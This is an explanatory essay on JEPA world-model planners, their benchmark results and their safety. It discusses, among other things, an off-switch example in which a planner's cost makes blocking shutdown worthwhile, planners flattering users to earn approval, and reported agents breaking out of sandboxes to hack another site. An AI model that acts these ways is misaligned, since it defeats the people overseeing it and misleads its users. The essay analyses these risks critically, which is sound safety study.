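| Imitation (GCBC) | 100% | – | 75% | 84% |
| Better of two reinforcement learning methods | 100% | – | 33% | 64% |

LeWorldModel easily beat reinforcement learning from recordings on Push-T, but imitation did better on Cube. It did worst relative to its rivals on Two-Room, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suggested that images of a dot in two rooms vary too little to fill a 192-dimensional bell curve, which may leave the representation poorly organised. Later work found a more specific problem in how the planner measures its distance from the goal.

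### Good predictions, bad plans

LeWorldModel encodes a picture of the goal as a list of 192 numbers and chooses the plan whose predicted final state, also a list of 192 numbers, is closest to it in squared straight-line distance. The planner looks at most 25 moves ahead, so when the goal is 100 moves away, it depends on this distance to measure partial progress. Nothing in the model's training makes the distance match the number of moves still needed.

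A small example shows why accurate prediction isn't enough for planning. Suppose a perfect world model represents the current state as (0, 0) and two possible goals as (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first goal looks nearer. If the first number in every representation is multiplied by 10, the model can predict just as accurately, but the first goal is now at (10, 0) and looks five times as far away as the second. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) proves that for any two goals in different directions, two equally accurate models can differ on which is closer.

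LeWorldModel's second loss term limits such stretching, but it can introduce a different distortion. Suppose that in the recordings, a robot gripper's sideways position had a standard deviation of 10 cm and its height had one of only 1 cm. Giving both directions the same spread makes a 1 cm error in height count as much as a 10 cm error sideways. If the planner can't reach the goal exactly, it will choose a 5 cm sideways error over a 1 cm error in height, regardless of which error matters more for the task.

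In *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models*, Kang, Oh and colleagues (2026) analysed this distortion in a simplified linear setting and proved that the chosen plans can remain worse than the best available ones even as the prediction error shrinks to zero. Letting training set a different spread for each direction gave a higher success rate than LeWorldModel in all four environments they tested.

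*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) examines the failures on Two-Room. For one goal, the distance used for planning ranked positions almost correctly within 12 pixels, but farther out it stopped increasing with the true length of the route. Some distant areas looked closer to the goal than the places around them, and the agent got stuck there. The representation still contained the agent's position, but the planner used that information incorrectly.

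They propose that the representations lie near a curved surface, like points on a horseshoe, whose two ends are close in a straight line but far apart along the metal. They therefore take a sample of training images and link pairs that are among each other's 15 nearest neighbours. The planner then prefers plans with the shortest route through these links from the predicted final state to the goal. This requires no retraining, and for goals 75 steps away it raised success on Two-Room from 27% to 95%. Giving the original planner four times as many candidate plans raised its success by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task.

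*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) independently reached a similar conclusion. LeWorldModel-style planning failed at long range even though the model's prediction error 75 steps ahead was less than a fifth of the error of assuming nothing changed. Replacing only the planning objective raised success on distant goals from 26% to 98%.

### Learning a better measure of progress

Bai and Xiong's Progress-JEPA learns a cost from the order of events in recorded demonstrations. If one image comes 12 steps after another, training pushes the cost of getting from the earlier image to the later one towards 12. The cost can differ by direction, because knocking a block off a table is easier than putting it back. The method also trains the model to predict several steps ahead, as the planner requires. On Push-T, the cost had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of steps between two images,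 compared with 0.65 for LeWorldModel's distance.

In Bai and Xiong's own tests under matched conditions, Progress-JEPA raised success on Cube from LeWorldModel's 68.0% to 82.2%. Gains on the other three tasks were between 1 and 2.6 percentage points. For Cube and Push-T, however, the planner used the ordinary straight-line distance rather than the new cost. The new training had improved the representation, but planning with the new cost worked less well.

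The difference was largest on Push-T, where planning with the same trained model succeeded 69% of the time using the new cost and 86% using the straight-line distance. Most of the extra failures came after the agent had touched the block. A rough count of the remaining steps helps the agent reach the block, but the end of the task depends on the block's exact position and angle, which the straight-line distance seems to capture better.

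Singh found another case in which the more accurate measure was less useful. An estimate of the agent's position predicted physical distance very accurately, but a cost learned from the time between images led to better plans. The learned cost assigned a 24% higher value to crossing the wall between the rooms, and accounting for the wall matters more for finding a route than exact distances do. As with reward models, researchers can't judge a planning cost by its accuracy alone, so they have to test it by planning with it.

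The predictor can also make planning worse by predicting similar results for different actions. When a robot works at a table, most of the scene stays still, so a model can achieve a low average error by predicting that nothing will change. Every plan then has the same predicted result, and the planner can't choose between them. *AD-WM* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the predictor to estimate changes and adds a loss that requires its predictions to reveal which action was taken.

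The new training helped most on a harder version of Cube, in which the gripper starts away from the cube. LeWorldModel succeeded in 73.3% of ordinary Cube tests but only 3.7% of the harder ones. With the new training, it succeeded in 52.0% of the harder ones. The ordinary Cube score is therefore a poor guide to whether a planner can approach and pick up a cube. Qiu and colleagues also tried their method on a real robot arm, using V-JEPA 2's encoder. Success at basic pick-and-place rose from 42.2% to 71.1%, without any training data from their laboratory.

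### Prediction errors and short horizons

Planners can fail even with a good cost function. Prediction errors build up over a long plan, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with length. With ten options per action, there are 100,000 plans of five actions and 10²⁰ plans of twenty. Assran and colleagues give both problems as reasons V-JEPA 2 struggles with long tasks, and Maes and colleagues also list short planning horizons as a limitation of LeWorldModel.

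Overoptimisation makes these errors more harmful. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that a plan benefiting from them can look better than the recorded actions while moving further from the situations covered by the model's training data.

You et al. measured how much of the failure came from prediction errors and how much from the planner's cost function. They replaced the world model's predictions with the simulator, which makes no errors, and ran the planner with each cost function. The table shows success on the most distant goals, from 100 test cases per task.

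| | Two-Room | Cube | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line cost, learned predictions | 24% | 31% | 14% |
| Straight-line cost, perfect predictions | 19% | 38% | 13% |
| Route-based cost, learned predictions | 94% | 50% | 28% |
| Route-based cost, perfect predictions | 100% | 74% | 36% |

Perfect predictions hardly helped while the planner kept the straight-line cost. With the better cost, they added 24 points on Cube, so prediction errors were also a serious problem there. Even with both improvements, the planner failed almost two-thirds of the time on Push-T. You and colleagues think contact between objects is partly to blame. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks much like one holding it, but only the second lifts the cube when raised. Their tests drew goals from the recordings used to train the world model, so performance on unfamiliar goals could be worse.

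### Reinforcement learning inside a world model

An agent can also practise inside a world model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used one to train Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. They wanted it to collect diamonds without practising in the real game. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond.

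The researchers first trained a world model to predict video, using 2,541 hours of recorded play. They then trained a policy to imitate the players and a reward model to predict when a subtask, such as making a tool, was complete. Finally, they trained the policy further by reinforcement learning inside the world model, with the reward model supplying the rewards. As in RLHF, a KL penalty kept the policy close to a frozen copy made before this last stage.

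In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. Google's pretrained Gemma 3 model, trained to imitate the same recordings, made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Dreamer 4 also did better after practicing inside the world model than after imitation alone, with larger gains on harder subtasks. The researchers gave Dreamer 4 the subtasks in order, so it had some help with long-term planning.

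Dreamer 4 supports part of LeCun's argument. Its world model learned mostly by observation. When the researchers supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as when they supplied all of them. Training the agent inside the model also avoids slow and dangerous real-world trials, which LeCun gives as a reason to minimise reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning still produced a large part of the agent's skill, and the trained policy acts directly, without searching through plans. No JEPA planner described above has completed a task nearly as long, though none has attempted Minecraft under the same conditions.

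Reinforcement learning can also improve a planner. Sommer and Schilling used temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning technique, to estimate how many steps remain to the goal. If the next state seems to be 9 steps away, training moves the estimate for the current state towards 10. When a standard planner using LeWorldModel minimized this estimate, it reached goals 100 steps away in Two-Room 73.0% of the time, up from 13.3%. The same change didn't help with PLDM's world model, where success went from 52.0% to 49.3%.

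They then trained a network to improve plans, using the learned cost as its training signal. It succeeded 99.3% of the time with LeWorldModel and 94.0% with PLDM, and simulated only 9 plans per decision instead of 9,000. The training needed no trials in the environment, except to choose which saved version of the network to use. LeCun's design includes a critic that learns in much the same way, so these results fit the design better than they fit his advice to abandon reinforcement learning. The route-based cost from You and colleagues shows that a planner can sometimes manage without reinforcement learning, but they tested it on goals within the range of the recordings.

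### From moving objects to helping people

In text-based tasks, a language model can act as the world model. WebDreamer, a 2024 system, uses a language model to describe what would probably happen after each of several possible actions on a website, then takes the action with the most promising predicted result. It completed more tasks than the same model did when choosing actions directly. Such predictions are useful on the web because an agent can't safely test some actions, such as pressing a "buy" button, to find out what they do.

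Meta applied a related idea to programming in its Code World Model (2025), a language model trained on records of how a program's variables change as each line runs. Meta also trained it with a lot of reinforcement learning, so its overall scores on programming tasks don't show how much the world-model training contributed. Both systems are evidence that predicting consequences helps an agent, but because they predict text one token at a time, they don't support LeCun's proposal to make the predictions in an abstract, continuous space.

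JEPA models have played a smaller role in language tasks. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combined system answered questions about videos very well for its size of about 8 billion parameters. But the JEPA did no planning in this system. Its encoder only supplied a representation of the video, which the language model used to write the answers.

Nobody has yet shown a JEPA planner doing the work of an assistant, such as explaining a diagnosis or helping someone write a difficult letter. To plan a letter, the system would have to predict how the reader would respond to different drafts and judge which response was best. The robot experiments avoid the need for such judgment by giving the planner a picture of the desired result, but a good letter has no equivalent.

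LeCun considers large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, but his company, AMI Labs, has made little public that would help test this view. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reported in September that AMI Labs and other world-model companies were attracting a lot of money but staying silent about their products, and that even some partners and suppliers didn't know exactly what the companies were building. The published evidence for JEPA planning comes mainly from Meta and university researchers. V-JEPA 2 was a Meta project, and the LeWorldModel team listed affiliations with three universities, the Mila research institute and a Samsung laboratory.

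## Where would a planner's objectives come from, and would it be safer?

A planner's objectives come from whoever writes or trains its cost function. LeCun argues that a planner would be safer than a tuned language model, and in the Harvard lecture he asked for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning can cover only a small fraction of possible prompts, so people keep finding prompts that get around it. A planner would check the predicted result of each plan against fixed rules before acting.

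LeCun's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee while a person stands in its way. If the only cost is the time until the coffee arrives, the planner isn't penalized for pushing the person aside. He would therefore add guardrails, which are cost terms that training can't change. One might rise steeply as the robot's arm approaches a person. The planner applies the guardrails to every state it predicts, so a plan that delivers the coffee but knocks someone over gets a high cost.

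LeCun repeated the argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, he said that fine-tuning alone can't fully constrain a language model, and that future systems could evaluate safety constraints before they act. He admitted that this would not be simple but called it an engineering problem. At the same event, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The two statements are compatible if fine-tuning stops most dangerous answers but misses some. The case for guardrails then depends on how much harm the missed answers do and whether guardrails would miss fewer.

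In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, a Fortune interview from the same month, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about recent incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. In July, for instance, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. LeCun said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

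If he is right about the agents, the incidents also point to a risk with planners. An agent that does what its developers asked and still breaks into another company has an incomplete objective. A planner with the same objective could break in too, unless someone had thought to write a guardrail against leaving the sandbox and the planner could tell when it was about to leave.

### Costs and hard limits

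In LeCun's slides, the guardrails are terms in the total that the planner minimises, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh them. Suppose each second of delay adds 1 point to the total and brushing against a person adds 10. If going round the person takes 15 seconds longer, the planner will brush against them.

The designer can give the guardrail a much larger weight, or make it a hard limit, so that the planner rejects any plan that breaks it. Only a hard limit fits the claim that a planner *cannot* act against its guardrails. But almost no action near a person has zero risk, so a robot allowed no risk would stand still. The designer therefore has to allow some risk with each action, and these small risks add up. A robot that chooses ten actions a second makes 288,000 choices in an eight-hour day. If each choice carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of hurting someone, the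 chance of an injury that day would be 25%.

### The guarantee covers only predicted states

Even if a hard limit is perfect and the planner obeys it, a wrong prediction can lead to harm, because the limit applies to what the world model predicts. If the model predicts that a person will stand still, a plan to pass close behind them satisfies the limit, but the person may then step back into the robot.

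Replanning helps only if the robot notices in time that something has changed. V-JEPA 2's planner needed 16 seconds to choose each action, and a person can cross a kitchen faster than that. A robot that works near people would need much faster planning, or a simple reflex that stops the arm on contact.

LeCun would answer that he is trying to build better world models. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports him saying that large language models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. His argument is sound on this point, because a system that can't predict what an action will do can't check the result against a rule. But this also means that the design's safety is limited by the accuracy of its predictions, which still fail on fairly simple tasks with blocks and cubes.

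Prompts could also still cause trouble, because a user who can't switch off a fixed guardrail can still mislead the system about the world. A robot with a camera can check a claim that the figure by the coffee machine is a mannequin, but an assistant that communicates only in text often can't check what it is told. If someone who asks about a lethal dose claims to be a hospital pharmacist, the predicted harm of answering depends on whether the world model represents the claim as true. A convincing liar would therefore get the answer even though the guardrail worked as designed.

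Another gap is that the fast policies that learn to copy a planner act without running the world model, so nothing checks their actions against the guardrails. A policy that has copied thousands of safe plans will probably act safely in familiar situations, but this is the same kind of assurance that fine-tuning gives. A designer could have the world model check each action first, but this would make the policy slower.

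### Harm has to be recognised before it can be forbidden

Some guardrails are easy to write because a sensor measures the relevant quantity directly. A robot can measure the force on its arm, the temperature of its motor or the charge in its battery, and a fixed rule can set a limit for each. LeCun's 2022 paper lists several guardrails of this kind.

A guardrail against harming people has to calculate harm from the world model's representation of the scene, because no sensor measures it directly. The representation is a list of numbers, and the network has learned for itself what they encode, so someone must find out which combinations of them indicate that a person is in danger. The usual way is to train a detector on labelled examples, which makes the guardrail a learned network with errors of its own. The representation may also omit what the detector needs. A JEPA drops details that are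 hard to predict, which may include the movements of a toddler.

A fixed guardrail can change in meaning if the encoder keeps learning. Suppose the 17th number in the representation records the distance to the nearest person, and the guardrail requires it to stay above half a metre. With further learning, that number may come to record something else, such as the distance to the nearest wall. The guardrail would then no longer protect people, even though its formula hadn't changed. The developer can freeze the encoder, which stops it learning about new surroundings, or retrain the detector along with the encoder, which means that part of the guardrail is no longer immutable.

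Indirect harm is even harder to guard against. A rule about distance can keep a household robot from hitting people, but an assistant that manages someone's savings can ruin that person through reckless investments. A guardrail against this would need to recognise which investments are reckless, and experts disagree about that.

### How a planner finds its model's mistakes

A planner can exploit errors in its world model much as a policy exploits errors in a reward model, because an error that makes a bad plan look good also makes the planner more likely to choose it.

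Suppose the coffee robot has three routes, and it loses 1 point per second and 1,000 points per collision. Its world model predicts that the person will stay still, so the robot estimates no risk in squeezing behind them. In fact the person steps back one time in ten, so the average penalty for that route is 100 points higher than the robot estimates.

| | Predicted cost | True average cost | Error |
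|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the person to leave | 30 | 31 | 1 |
| Go round the table | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Squeeze behind the person | 8 | 108 | 100 |

The model is nearly right about two of the three routes but wrong about the third, which the planner chooses. A person checking the model's accuracy on ordinary recordings might never discover the problem, because few recordings would show a robot squeezing behind someone.

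More search can make this worse. A planner that refines 300 candidates over ten rounds considers 3,000 plans. Suppose 1,000 of them are dangerous shortcuts, and the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 1,000. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous shortcut gets through is 63%. If that shortcut also scores best among the remaining plans, the planner will choose it. So a guardrail that catches 99.9% of dangerous plans could still fail on most trips. The chance is lower when the guardrail makes the same errors on similar plans, as it tends to, but later rounds of search raise it by concentrating on the plans that score best.

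As with reward models, one remedy is to train several world models and penalise plans on which they disagree. Suppose four of five world models predict a cost of 8 for the shortcut, and the fifth, which assigns a 5% chance to the person stepping back, predicts 58. The average is 18 and the standard deviation is 20. The five models nearly agree on the other two routes.

| | Average of five models | Standard deviation | Sum |
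|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the person to leave | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| Go round the table | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Squeeze behind the person | 18 | 20 | 38 |

Averaging alone isn't enough, because the shortcut still has the lowest average cost, at 18. Adding the standard deviation as a penalty gives the shortcut the highest cost, so the robot goes round the table. Planning for the worst prediction also sends it round the table here, because the shortcut's cost is then 58. The design in LeCun's slides allows this kind of caution, because the world model can produce several plausible outcomes for one plan and the planner can minimise the cost of the worst one.

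These methods still miss any danger that all five models fail to predict. They also make the robot less likely to try anything new, because the outcome is uncertain, and this conflicts with the exploration that LeCun wants.

Developers can also restrict the search to plans that resemble recorded ones. This keeps the search where the world model is accurate but makes the planner less able to handle new situations. Physical limits are cruder but more dependable, because they work even when the world model is wrong. For example, a robot's motors can be made too weak to injure anyone.

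### Who writes the cost of a helpful answer?

A camera can record the outcome of the coffee robot's task. For an assistant, somebody has to define the cost of an unhelpful answer, and no formula for it exists. In the 2024 podcast interview, LeCun suggested planning with a reward model trained on people's ratings. The planner's cost would then be that model's score with its sign reversed, and it would be affected by the same noisy labels and mistaken judges.

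Planning could make some of these problems worse. Suppose someone asks whether a lump in their neck is anything to worry about. They would give a 7 to a reply that tells them to see a doctor this week, and a 9 to a warm reply saying that such lumps are usually harmless. Under RLHF, a policy drifts towards the second kind of reply over many rounds of training. A planner that can predict readers' reactions could find such a reply in a single search, even if no training example resembled it.

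In the coffee example, a better world model makes the robot safer because it predicts the collision. Here the fault is in the objective, so a better model of people only makes the planner more skilled at getting approval, whether or not the approval is deserved.

A designer could instead score later outcomes, such as the person's health after a year. But the world model would then have to predict a year ahead, and current planners struggle with a hundred moves in a maze. Someone would also have to decide how much needless anxiety to accept for one earlier diagnosis. A guardrail against false statements would help in the lump example, but it needs a way to recognise falsehoods, and the reassuring reply might contain none, since most such lumps are harmless.

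### Byrnes's critique and the replies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known criticism of the proposal in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). It concerns the intrinsic cost, the fixed part of the design that sets the system's ultimate goals. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests giving it animal-like drives: something like pain and hunger, curiosity, and social drives such as enjoying people's company, enjoying their praise, and "finding their pain unpleasant".

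Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to program the social drives. Researchers can tie pain and hunger to sensors, and they have written working versions of curiosity. A capable planner with only those drives would act to keep its battery charged and to learn new things, but its objectives would not include people's welfare. The paper names empathy as one possible drive but gives no method for producing it.

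The obvious ways to define the intrinsic cost leave loopholes. If the cost rises whenever the system sees a face in pain, the planner can lower it by helping the person, by leaving the room or by giving them a reason to hide their pain. If the cost falls when people praise the system, the planner can lower it by flattering them. RLHF has the same gap between a measure and its purpose, but LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the system can't drift towards bad behaviour. That would also preserve any mistake in the cost until a developer corrects it.

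Byrnes thinks the problem is hard but not hopeless, because designers can choose the drives, the training data and the environment the system learns in. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone needs to solve it in advance.

LeCun compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made reliable by building them, finding faults and improving the design. 박 reports that he said in Seoul that AI development is safer than building jets if there are proper safety standards, and that AI will improve gradually across many fields, so no system will suddenly acquire superhuman powers and take control. Much of the engineering that has made driverless cars safer follows this pattern of testing and repair. The approach works when people can see a failure and are still able to fix it, but they might not see the failure of a planner that earned approval by misleading its users.

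Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, doubts that repairs can keep up. At a United Nations meeting in September 2026, he said that serious risk arises when a system has a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and surroundings that let it act. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum (2026)* quotes his prediction that, if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, there will almost certainly be AIs "smart enough to go through our defenses". They might do this by persuading a person, which no sandbox prevents. LeCun's account of the recent break-ins concerns the surroundings, and Bengio's point is that improving those would not change the system's goal.

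LeCun has also long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. That is true of a planner, whose cost function determines its aims, but a planner can resist interference without any such desire. Suppose that failing to deliver the coffee adds 100 points to a robot's cost function, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch the robot off before it delivers. This adds 5 points to the expected cost of any plan that leaves the switch working, so if blocking the switch adds only 1 point, doing so lowers the total. Present-day planners don't do this, because their world models contain no off switches. A much better world model would include them, and the designer would need a guardrail against blocking them.

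Another reply is that the system never keeps one goal for long, because the configurator changes the cost for each task. This limits how far ahead the planner has reason to scheme. But the planner still minimises the current cost while a task lasts, and a task such as running a company could last for years.

### Does less reinforcement learning make a system safer?

Safety researchers have argued about this on online forums, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as reinforcement learning. The broadest definition covers any attempt to choose actions that score well, which includes a planner that minimises total cost. Russell and Norvig write in their standard AI textbook that reinforcement learning might be considered to encompass all of AI. On this broad definition, LeCun's design is reinforcement learning, and replacing RLHF with it would not reduce reliance on reinforcement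 learning.

Others reserve the term "reinforcement learning" for model-free methods, which excludes planning. An intermediate definition has three conditions: some outputs are better than others, nobody can say what the ideal output would have been, and the system therefore has to explore. Searching a fully known map for the shortest route doesn't meet the third condition, while a robot that experiments to improve its world model meets all three.

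The third definition is useful because it identifies what makes a system hard to predict. A model trained only to predict web text will usually continue a passage much as a web page would. Before DeepMind trained AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, people could have predicted that its moves would tend to win, but not which moves it would prefer. A planner is unpredictable in the same way because it is built to find actions that nobody demonstrated. Some of these will be clever solutions and others will be exploits. The danger comes from searching hard for a high score on an imperfect measure, and planning does this whatever it is called.

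Removing reinforcement learning from the *training* may still have a benefit. Training against a grader can give a policy a new aim directed at the grader, as the experiments on o3 suggest, and that aim is then hidden in billions of weights. A world model is trained only to predict, so its training is much less likely to give it aims. Byrnes is critical of the design as a whole but moderately optimistic that such a model can remain only a predictor. The benefit is smaller if the critic or a fast policy learns by reinforcement, as in several of the planners that work best.

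### What people can read and change

A planner's clearest advantage is that the developer knows where its goal is specified. If a tuned language model flatters its users, the developer has to retrain it or return to an earlier version, because the flattery isn't stored in any particular weight. With a planner, the developer can add a term to the cost function without changing the world model, and the change takes effect with the next plan. The change may still be wrong, but the developer can test it in an afternoon.

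People can also inspect a planner's plans and predictions, both before and after it acts. After a near miss, an engineer could look up what the coffee robot had predicted. If it predicted that the person would stand still, the world model needs fixing, and if it predicted a collision and went ahead, the guardrail was too weak. For slow, high-stakes decisions such as a course of medical treatment, a person could approve each plan before it is carried out. A policy that maps situations directly to actions keeps no comparable record of predictions, though language models that write out their reasoning offer something similar.

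It is less certain how much an inspector would understand. LeWorldModel's prediction is a list of 192 numbers, and a person needs another network to turn it into a picture, which can show only what that network learned to draw. The critic's estimate of distant costs is a single number with no explanation. An inspector can see that the planner chose an action because its plan had the lowest predicted cost, but not why that cost was low. Even this makes planners easier to audit than an ordinary policy, which is a good reason to prefer them, particularly for robots.

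### Bengio's predictor without goals

Bengio distrusts training for approval as much as LeCun does, but he would begin with a system that has no objective. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told *80,000 Hours* podcast host Wiblin that current models pick up unintended goals both from imitating people and from being trained to please them. He calls his alternative Scientist AI.

Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a statement is true, whereas an ordinary language model predicts what a person would write next. Many web pages repeat the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, so a text predictor gives that sentence a fair chance of appearing, but a predictor of truth should give it a probability close to zero. Bengio compares such a system to a weather model, which forecasts rain but has no preference about whether it rains. He expects to keep most of the data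 and techniques behind today's models and to change mainly the training objective and the data's format.

The predictor's first use would be as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause each of several kinds of harm, and the action goes ahead only if the estimates are low enough. This resembles LeCun's guardrail, but people state the harms in ordinary language, so they don't have to work out which numbers in a representation stand for them. They still have to list the harms and choose the probability limits. The predictor also has to be right about actions that a capable agent has selected, and that selection may again favor actions whose harm the predictor underestimates.

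Bengio has more recently extended the design to agents. The developer would ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and build a policy from the answers. But ranking actions by this combined probability can favour a more dangerous one. Suppose one action has a 99% chance of achieving the user's goal and a 95% chance of being safe, while for another the chances are 80% and 99.99%. If the two chances are independent, the first action succeeds on both counts 94% of the time and the second only 80%, even though the first is 500 times as likely to cause harm. The developer could prevent this by setting a separate limit on the probability of harm.

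Bengio says he has worked out mathematical conditions that make the AI vanishingly unlikely to do something bad of its own accord. As of April, he had not published the theory paper, which was to cover only the version without goals. His non-profit, LawZero, had raised about $35 million and hoped to raise hundreds of millions with government support, but a model to rival the leading ones would cost billions. In January, Fortune (2026) noted that the approach contrasts sharply with that of most leading laboratories, which are building agents.

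Critics doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice and think the work may come too late because the leading models are improving so fast. Wiblin also questioned Bengio's suggestion that a truth-seeking model might be more capable than current ones, since companies would then have a strong reason to build it. Bengio replied that the companies hadn't seen the mathematics and were too absorbed in competing with each other to try a different approach. He may be right, but no one has yet trained a large Scientist AI, so there is less evidence for it than for JEPA planners, which have at least been used to move cups.

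Bengio accepts that his guarantee covers only what an AI does of its own accord, and that anyone who controls the system can remove the guardrail or give it a harmful goal. The same limit applies to LeCun's design. Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than an accidental loss of control, and he wants international agreements to prevent such a takeover.
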